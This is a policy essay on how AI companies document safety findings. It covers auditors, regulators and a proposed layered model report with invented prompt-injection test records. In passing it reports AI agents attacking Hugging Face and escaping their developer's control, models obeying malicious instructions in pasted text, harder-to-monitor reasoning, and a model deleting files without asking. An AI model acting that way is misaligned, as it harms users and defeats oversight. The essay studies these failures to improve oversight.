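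To check for omissions, outsiders also need commitments specific enough that they can tell when a company breaks one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many elements were missing or under-specified. Low scores are understandable in a young field, but a company that never defines tiers can't be caught leaving one out, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

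Vague wording also helps a company answer a complaint. In February, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the report it released with the model, so it explained its reading of the rule at the same time as it applied it.

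A reader who notices that the tiers are missing can't tell why. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, decided that other headings covered the subject, or not assigned them at all. The AI Office is probably in the best position to find out. OpenAI treats the EU's Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, but the EU's version is confidential and California's must be public. If OpenAI sells Astra in Europe, the AI Office should already have the Model Report and could check it for a loss-of-control assessment in an afternoon, though it would have to keep the contents confidential.

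### How much has to be secret?

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of what they know. A detailed account of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks could teach somebody a step they were missing. Describing how a safeguard detects misuse makes the safeguard easier to evade, and published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which makes the test unreliable. Some details would mainly help competitors.

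The reasons for withholding information apply more to methods than to conclusions. A company can publish the tier a model reached and withhold the tests behind it. Some conclusions are exceptions. For example, a finding that a monitor misses a particular kind of attack is useful to attackers until the company fixes the monitor. The company could tell a regulator at once and the public later.

A company can also easily prove that a confidential report existed on the day of release. That day, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a word. A court or regulator that later obtains the report can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed the file since, though not that its contents are true.

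Confidential files may also contain less than outsiders expect. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. A regulator who could read every safety report inside OpenAI that week would probably have found nothing about the attack. To catch such failures, outsiders have to examine the company's monitoring as well as its reports.

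### Auditors with different levels of access

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to check what the public version leaves out. Auditors could examine a model's internal workings and training, how the company divides up its computing power, and records of the company's safety decisions. They could also interview staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarize material that the company can't hand over, though the auditors would then have to trust that system.

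An auditor with a week of access and a copy of the system card can't offer the same assurance as one who has interviewed the engineers. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. They recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- **Level 2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's own statements, and a look at the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach it soon.
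- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't feasible yet. At the top level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

An audit at Level 1 can be careful and honest and still miss a deception. If a company says it "passed an independent audit" without giving the level, most readers will assume too much, as they might with a badge on a chatbot. Printing the level beside the audit's conclusion would help experienced buyers, but nobody has tested whether ordinary readers would understand it.

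To keep findings from going out of date, the proposal would also have auditors state the assumptions behind each one. A finding would lapse automatically if any of its assumptions stopped being true. This would have been useful for the outdated alignment rating in the Claude Opus 5 card.

Keeping auditors independent is the harder problem. Brundage and colleagues say that developers now grant access through one-off contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The public rarely sees the terms of these contracts. They propose standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and new ways of paying auditors. They would also have a separate body supervise auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for American financial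 auditors. Several contributors to the paper work for organizations that already test frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problems first-hand and would gain from a larger market for audits.

The plan seems to give regulators too little access. The company's board and executives would get the full audit report and the public would get a summary or redacted version, but regulators would see the full report only "in some cases". If no regulator has the full report, public readers have to trust that the company and an auditor it probably paid have summarized it fairly.

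### What reviewers of Anthropic have seen

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in letting outsiders examine its arguments about risk, so the reviews it has received are a good test of how this works in practice. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. This disagreement gives outsiders evidence that the reviewer did more than approve the text.

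The public saw a more limited version of METR's October 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Readers knew from its notice about the redactions that hidden evidence existed and that somebody competent had examined it, but they still had to take METR's word for what the evidence showed.

METR's tests of Opus 5.5 offered less assurance, partly because Anthropic had the opportunity to edit METR's account of them. Some right of reply is reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. But outsiders can't tell whether a company made any edits, or whether those edits only corrected errors. The reviewer could solve this by publishing a list of the changes the company requested and which ones the reviewer accepted, with sensitive details removed.

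Voluntary access is also easy to withdraw. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that Anthropic didn't let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but in each case it chose who got access.

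### When the regulator gets redactions too

A government can compel disclosure, at least in principle, but California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows how hard this can be. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders, and that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint gives only one side's allegations, and CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) was published without a response from OpenAI.

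If the allegations are accurate, the state's investigation had to rely on material that the company had already edited. The figure of 80 incidents is public only because the state put it in the complaint, and readers don't know how serious most of them were. The suit's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack didn't trigger SB 53's disclosure duties. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. In August, the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents.

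The Carnegie report on California's law, whose lead writer is Scott Singer, also covers how the state can verify what companies tell it. It urges California to improve evaluation, require fuller incident reports, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also lists early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. The Midas Project's complaint is a good reason to settle the level of detail soon. If California required each framework to identify which conclusions the company will publish for each model, OpenAI and its critics would have much less to dispute.

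Staffing matters as much as legal powers. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' confidential risk summaries. That office will need more people who can judge whether a safety argument is sound.

### The choices behind a result

An auditor or regulator who sees all the results may still miss the decisions that produced them. Martino Lena argues that companies make value judgments throughout their safety work and then present them as technical steps. She gives an example from the Astra card. If a model refuses a dangerous task during a capability test, the testers don't know whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was able but unwilling.

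Suppose a model gets 100 dangerous tasks, completes 30, refuses 40 and fails 30. OpenAI counts refusals as successes, so the model would score 70 percent. Counting them as failures would give 30 percent. OpenAI disclosed its choice, which is cautious because it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it. But another company could count refusals as failures, and a regulator comparing the two scores would think that company's model was much safer.

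A company's decision to stop testing affects what its results can show. Suppose a company asks its model to do something dangerous 100 times and the model never succeeds. If the true success rate were 3 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). The company has ruled out rates much above 3 percent, but not a rate of 1 percent. After 1,000 failures, the limit falls to about 0.3 percent. The company could truthfully report "no successful attempts" in both cases, and the number of attempts depends on how much risk and expense it was willing to accept. The result would be less reliable if the company had stopped because the latest round happened to look good.

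More testing can't settle some choices. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's and released Astra anyway, relying mainly on Astra's alignment. Better measurements could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but people would still have to decide how much deterioration was acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office write and maintain a public list of the steps where such judgments are unavoidable, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Companies would have to say where each of their decisions falls on the list and explain the principle behind it. The office could then see which companies were consistent outliers, ask them why, and hold somebody responsible if a choice turned out badly, but it wouldn't tell companies what to decide. The next revision of the Code of Practice could include the list.

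Requiring AI companies to explain a set list of choices is a good idea, because in the Model Report the company largely decides which of its judgments need justifying. The main danger is boilerplate. Vendors filling in the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet answered open questions with vague phrases, and AI companies could explain every choice as "informed by expert judgment". Entries would need to give specifics, such as the number of attempts, the date testing stopped, who decided to stop and what result would have made them continue. The AI Office would also have to keep adding to the list, since it can't include choices that nobody has thought of yet.

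### A safety case that nobody checked

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the hazards and argues that the operator has dealt with them. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the British government, and *The Nimrod Review*, his 2009 report, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

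BAE Systems had prepared the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", while giving the impression at the handover meeting that the work was finished. QinetiQ's staff hadn't read the reports, but the company signed off on them, and the ministry relied on both companies. Many of the people involved also assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

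A public summary could truthfully have said that the manufacturer had completed a safety case and an independent adviser had approved it. Each organization had access to the full text, but none had tried hard to find out whether the argument was wrong.

An AI company's staff could easily repeat this mistake by assuming that the next model is safe because the last one was. A reviewer with 10 days may spend them reading the company's argument instead of testing it. Her report should therefore describe how she tried to disprove the company's conclusion. "We reviewed the report" is much weaker evidence than "we asked for the monitoring logs, reran two tests and got a worse result on one".

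### When a confidential layer helps

A company can withhold evidence from the public and still be overseen well, but the public version must give a conclusion for every risk the company promised to assess and mark each place where evidence is withheld. A reviewer whom the company can't dismiss must then compare the public version with the full one. The reviewer must be free to announce that the two versions conflict, even without revealing the details, and a regulator must be able to act on that warning.

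Confidential documentation hides a failure when the public sees the reassurances but not the doubts, which can happen without anyone lying. For example, a company may announce that outsiders tested its model but leave the testers' list of limitations in a confidential appendix. A regulator and an auditor may each assume that the other checked the logs. A rating may stay on a website after the confidential argument for it has changed.

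The burden of proof should also depend on what the company leaves out. A company deserves the benefit of the doubt when it withholds the recipe from a weapons test, but not when it withholds a conclusion it committed to reaching. OpenAI could fill most of the gap in the Astra card by adding a single line to state the loss-of-control tier, or to admit that it never assigned one and explain why.

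## How could a layered model report be built and tested?

A company could make gaps like the one in the GPT-6 Astra card easier to spot by recording every important finding once, in a fixed form, and drawing every shorter version from that record. No experiment has yet tested this proposed design on the people who would use it.

### A proposal: one record for each claim

In the executive summary for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but is "more likely than previous models" to follow some malicious instructions. The blog post *Claude Opus 5.5 looks less like a flashy new model* (claudenews, 2026) identifies these as instructions pasted into a user's prompt. Someone who pastes a stranger's email into a chat and asks for a summary could therefore be passing on an attacker's instructions.

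The company's record of this finding might look like the table below. The figures are invented, as are the details of the test.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PASTE-01, version 2 |
| Claim | The model obeys malicious instructions in pasted text more often than Opus 5 does |
| Model | Final version of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Conditions | 600 pasted texts, one attempt each, medium effort for both models, no extra product safeguards |
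| Result | Obeyed 72 of 600 (12 percent); Opus 5 obeyed 30 of 600 (5 percent) |
| Uncertainty | 95 percent ranges of 10–15 and 4–7 percent; company staff wrote the texts, so real attacks may differ |
| Withheld | The 600 texts; seen by one named outside reviewer |
| What to do | Mark pasted text in user messages |

A record's model field would give the version tested, next to the result. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training, along with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. On page 11 of the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic explains that results come from the final snapshot with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, but somebody who looks up a single result on page 70 may never see that rule.

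The conditions also have to be the same for both models, or at least stated. Developers can set how much effort a Claude model puts into a task, and the default is medium for Opus 5.5 but high for Opus 5. In its guide to prompting Opus 5.5, Anthropic warns that the same effort level doesn't mean the same amount of thinking in different models. Comparing both models at medium effort is therefore imperfect, and an auditor might want results at several levels.

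The uncertainty field is particularly important for perfect scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, but the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent. The range also depends on whether the company counts attempts or distinct texts. If the 600 attempts in the example had been 60 texts tried 10 times each, and the model always reacted to the same text in the same way, the range for Opus 5.5 would be about 6 to 23 percent instead of 10 to 15.

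Anthropic already numbers the claims about misalignment in its August Risk Report, down to sub-claims like 3.1 and 5.2, so critics can specify which one they dispute. But those numbers depend on each claim's position in the document, which may change in the next report. Each claim should keep the same identifier for as long as anyone relies on it, with a version number that changes whenever the result does. With such a record, the outdated alignment rating in the Opus 5 card could have been updated automatically.

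Drawing every version from one record would prevent contradictory figures, but the descriptions of those figures could still conflict. One writer might describe 12 percent as "rarely" and another as "often". The company should therefore also store the wording for each audience in that record and have someone review all of it whenever the result changes.

### What existing proposals would contribute

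The closest published design is the Hazard-Aware System Card. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), proposes it as a "single, accessible source of truth" about an AI system's security and safety. The idea comes from software security, where each publicly known flaw gets a shared reference number, called a CVE number. The paper proposes giving AI safety hazards similar numbers and tracking which ones the developer has fixed.

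They also want more of the content to be machine-readable, so software can process it without a person reading it first. A bank's purchasing system could then flag any model that scored above 5 percent on PASTE-01, or send an alert when the company changed the record. With the current cards, somebody at the bank has to read each new PDF and notice what changed.

Hazards in a model are only partly comparable to software flaws. A programmer can usually show that a particular bug is gone, but if a model obeys 12 percent of malicious instructions one month and 3 percent the next, somebody has to decide whether that counts as fixed. A list of hazards also leaves out good results and missing tests, which a buyer needs to know about.

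STREAM, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in 2025, goes into more depth on a narrower subject. It first covered benchmarks of a model's ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, and it is meant to give outsiders enough detail to judge how rigorous a test was. The team consulted 23 experts and provided a three-page template and examples of good reporting. STREAM is a good basis for the conditions and uncertainty fields, at least in the version for auditors. But it covers how to describe the tests a company reports, so a layered report also needs something else, such as a fixed list of rows, to show which tests the company never ran.

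The CLeAR Documentation Framework, published in 2024 by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, sets out principles for making documentation comparable, legible, actionable and robust. These goals can conflict. An exact figure with its test conditions is easy to compare with another model's figure, but it may not be legible to somebody who wants to summarize an email. That is a good reason to vary the wording for different readers but keep the figure the same.

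The records would also need to be kept somewhere easy to find. NTIA suggested that the US government could make AI disclosures easier to access, as it does for company filings through the Securities and Exchange Commission's EDGAR database. If all companies filed their records in one place, a buyer could look up the same row for every model on the market.

### The first page

The first page would have the same rows for every company, since fixed rows have helped people compare companies and notice omissions. Here is a shortened example, again with invented entries:

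| Question | Answer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Does it obey instructions hidden in web pages? | In 2 percent of tests, within 15 attempts | WEB-01 |
| Does it obey instructions hidden in text a user pastes? | In 12 percent of tests, on the first attempt; 5 percent for the previous model | PASTE-01 |
| How often are its medical answers wrong in Spanish? | Not tested | MED-04 |
| Could it help someone make a biological weapon? | Company's rating: low. Tests withheld; seen by two named reviewers, who agreed | BIO-02 |
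| What is the most serious finding not covered above? | It sometimes deletes files without asking | OTHER-01 |

Companies must be able to enter "not tested", because if they had to give a result in every row, they might run quick, weak tests to fill the table. The record behind the entry should explain why the company didn't run the test and whether it plans to.

An entry marked "Withheld, seen by" needs to include the reviewer's name and what they examined. METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5, for example, focused on AI research, so writing only "seen by METR" beside a biological weapons rating would mislead readers. If nobody outside the company has seen the evidence, the entry should read "Withheld, seen by nobody outside the company".

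Developers would also all have to report the same kind of result in each row. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark results for prompt injection but didn't break them down by where the agent was working or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but didn't give the attack success rates themselves.

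### One finding for four readers

The company would use PASTE-01 to write a version of the finding for each main reader. The figures, dates and decisions in these samples are invented, as they are in the record.

The user's version would be the shortest:

> If you paste in an email or document from somebody else, this AI may follow instructions hidden in it. Don't let it send messages or spend money while it works on that text.

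She gets advice she can act on. Advising her to read the text first would be much less useful, because attackers can hide instructions where a person won't see them. She isn't shown the 12 percent figure, which is probably for the best, because it is the share of attacks that succeed and a hurried reader could mistake it for the share of pasted emails that cause trouble. If one email in 1,000 contained an attack, about 12 in every 100,000 emails would lead to a successful attack.

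The deployer needs the figure, because she decides what the product around the model is allowed to do:

> Opus 5.5 obeyed malicious instructions in pasted text in 12 percent of tests without product safeguards, against 5 percent for Opus 5. Mark pasted text before sending it to the model. Retest with documents like your customers' before upgrading, and require approval for payments and deletions. (PASTE-01)

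This warning is more prominent than the one she gets now. Anthropic's prompting guide tells developers that existing Opus 5 prompts "should perform well without changes" and asks them to start with the section that matches what they observe. The guide lists following instructions in pasted text as one of the problems and links to the remedy. But a successful attack may leave nothing to observe until a customer complains. She would see the proposed version before upgrading. It leaves out the range of uncertainty and who wrote the test, so she could still rely too much on the exact figure.

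An auditor would get the full record plus a list of reasons to doubt it:

> Attacks succeeded with 72 of the 600 texts, or 12 percent (95 percent range 10–15 percent). Each text was tried only once, so the result doesn't cover a persistent attacker. Company staff wrote the texts after seeing how Opus 5 failed. An AI model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Staff checked 50 of its judgments and disagreed with two. The texts are available on the company's premises.

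She can use this to plan a better test, for example by writing new texts or giving each attack 15 attempts. But she gets no advice on whether a business should use the model, and a busy deployer who opened this version by mistake might learn only that the test had problems.

The regulator's version would be about the decision to release:

> A known weakness got worse in this release. The company knew this on September 10 but still released the model on September 22 because its product safeguards blocked most of these attacks in a separate test (PASTE-02). The head of safeguards approved the decision. The company had confirmed no incidents by December 1 and will retest in January.

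An official now has a person to question, a second test to request and a date for following up. This version gives little detail on how the company ran the first test, so a regulator who found the reason for release too convenient would have to read the auditor's version.

All four versions would cite PASTE-01 and link to the public part of the record. A user who found her version too vague could read the auditor's version, except for the texts themselves, and see what had been simplified for her.

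### Asking an AI assistant instead

Readers may prefer to ask questions in their own words. A shop owner who has never heard of prompt injection could ask, "Can a customer trick my chatbot into giving refunds?" and an AI assistant could find the relevant records. This would help with the wording problem that made people miss Microsoft's "Web form" link.

Long privacy policies are a fair test of whether such answers can be trusted. Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025), in *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels*, had law students answer 64 multiple-choice questions about each of 149 companies' policies. Two trained students coded each policy independently, taking a median of 89 minutes. The performance of the AI models they then tested varied widely and remained low on many of the tasks.

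Those models are now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's assistants would perform. The task's difficulties are more lasting. Many policies were spread across several documents, and one website had 18. An assistant that read only one of them could give a confident but incomplete answer. Anthropic's rating of alignment risk would pose the same problem. Some policies didn't mention a subject at all, so the law students had to work out what the omission meant. The text was also sometimes ambiguous, and two careful readers reached different answers.

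The students agreed more often when they were more confident, so their stated confidence was informative. An assistant's stated confidence should pass the same test before anybody relies on it. Even rare errors add up over a long list of questions, as may have happened when an AI model read the app policies.

A record for each claim would help the assistant, which could look up a row instead of searching 200 pages for a test that may not be there. The assistant should cite a record for every answer. When it finds none, it should tell the reader that the company has reported nothing on the subject, rather than that it found no problems.

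Having Claude answer a customer's questions about whether Claude is safe also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic already includes a review by Claude in its August Risk Report and in the card for Opus 5. That may be a useful extra check, but it isn't independent. A machine-readable record would let a buyer use a rival company's assistant, or use two assistants and closely check the answers where they disagree.

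### An experiment with a missing test

To find out whether a layered report improves oversight, researchers could remove an important test from a model report and see who notices. Suppose a company is considering an AI agent that operates computers through the screen. The researchers would write a realistic report on a fictional model, based on a real system card, and leave out the test of attacks on such agents.

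They would recruit people who choose AI products for businesses and officials who buy or oversee them. Each person would read one report in one of two formats: a conventional system card with a summary written by the company, or the proposed first page with its records behind it. The underlying tests would be the same. Random assignment would also decide which of three reports the person got:

- **Complete:** nothing important is missing.
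- **Missing test with a row:** the first page has a row for the test, which reads "Not tested".
- **Missing test without a row:** the test is just as important, but nobody thought to include a row for it.

The test must include a complete report, because if every report had a gap, a format that simply made readers suspicious would appear to work very well. The hardest case for the proposal is the report that has no row for the missing test. Readers should easily spot a row marked "Not tested", but a tidy page of answers might make them less alert to a danger it doesn't list.

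The researchers should first ask readers whether they would buy the product, buy it with limits, ask for more evidence or reject it, and why. Readers could also write a message to the fictional company. Only then should the researchers ask whether any tests are missing and have each reader state how sure she is, because asking about missing tests earlier would alert readers to the gap. The worst result would be a format whose readers missed the gap, chose to buy the product and felt certain.

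Suppose 60 percent of people with the conventional report judge correctly whether an important test is missing, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 75 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when the formats are really equal, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The average of the two rates is 67.5 percent, so the number of readers needed in each group is:

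n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.675 × 0.325) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25)]² ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 152

Testing two formats with three reports would take six groups of 152, or 912 readers. Detecting a rise from 60 to 85 percent would take only 49 readers per group, but detecting a smaller rise, from 60 to 65 percent, would take about 1,470. If the researchers wanted separate results for deployers and officials, they would need 152 of each in every group, and they might not find enough willing officials with the right job. They could recruit officials from the hundreds of public bodies that already use the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet.

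The experimenters should decide beforehand what results would count against the design. It would fail if readers noticed the gap that has a row more often but still made the same purchase, because noticing alone doesn't protect anyone. It would also fail if readers became clearly worse at noticing the gap that has no row. Ruling out a 10-point drop in how often they notice that second gap would take about 377 readers per format, if the true rate were 60 percent in both formats, so that part of the experiment should have extra readers.

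Paying 912 readers $150 each for a one-hour session would cost about $137,000. That is a lot for a university department but very little for a company that trains frontier models. A second experiment could test the AI assistant once there is evidence on the simpler format.

### Cost, gaming and risks without a row

Keeping the records would cost more than a single experiment, because companies release new models so often. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 only 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Opus 5.5 60 days after Opus 5. Companies already collect most of the information for their system cards, so the main extra work would be writing and checking the shorter versions. They could write these only for findings that might change somebody's decision. Most users, for example, don't need a separate version of a protein design score.

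Small developers would find the report harder to complete, and requiring them to fill in every row could favor the largest companies. A sensible rule would let small developers write "Not tested" for less capable models without penalty, as long as buyers could see that entry.

Companies could also fill in the rows without telling readers much. In the summary table for Claude Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the capabilities entry only refers readers to section 8 of the system card, and the acceptable uses entry refers them to the usage policy. These references are useful, but a first page full of them would only tell readers where to look, like a table of contents.

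A company could also mislead readers more subtly by choosing favorable test conditions. If an attack works 1 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 15 times will succeed about 14 percent of the time. A company could truthfully enter either figure under "attack success rate". The row therefore has to specify the number of attempts, and someone outside the company has to set that number. Even then, companies would have a reason to train their models for the tests on the first page and neglect everything else. Outside testers could discourage this by keeping some of the test questions secret and replacing them regularly.

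The record also describes the model only as the company tested it. Maier complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the answer given on its launch page for Opus 5.5, and that the seller can change the quality of a hosted model through a setting that buyers can't see. If companies published a sample of each test, customers could rerun it every month and see whether the results still held.

The hardest problem is a danger that has no row in the table. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 on its launch page as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", and without a separate row for pasted text, the table would probably have given the same impression. A standards body could add rows every six months and keep the old ones long enough for buyers to compare models, but it would always be somewhat behind new dangers.

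The last row, "What is the most serious finding not covered above?", is meant to capture serious findings that the other rows miss. It is also the easiest row to abuse, because a company can fill it with something embarrassing but harmless. The outside reviewer who has seen the full record should therefore answer the same question, and both answers should appear on the first page.
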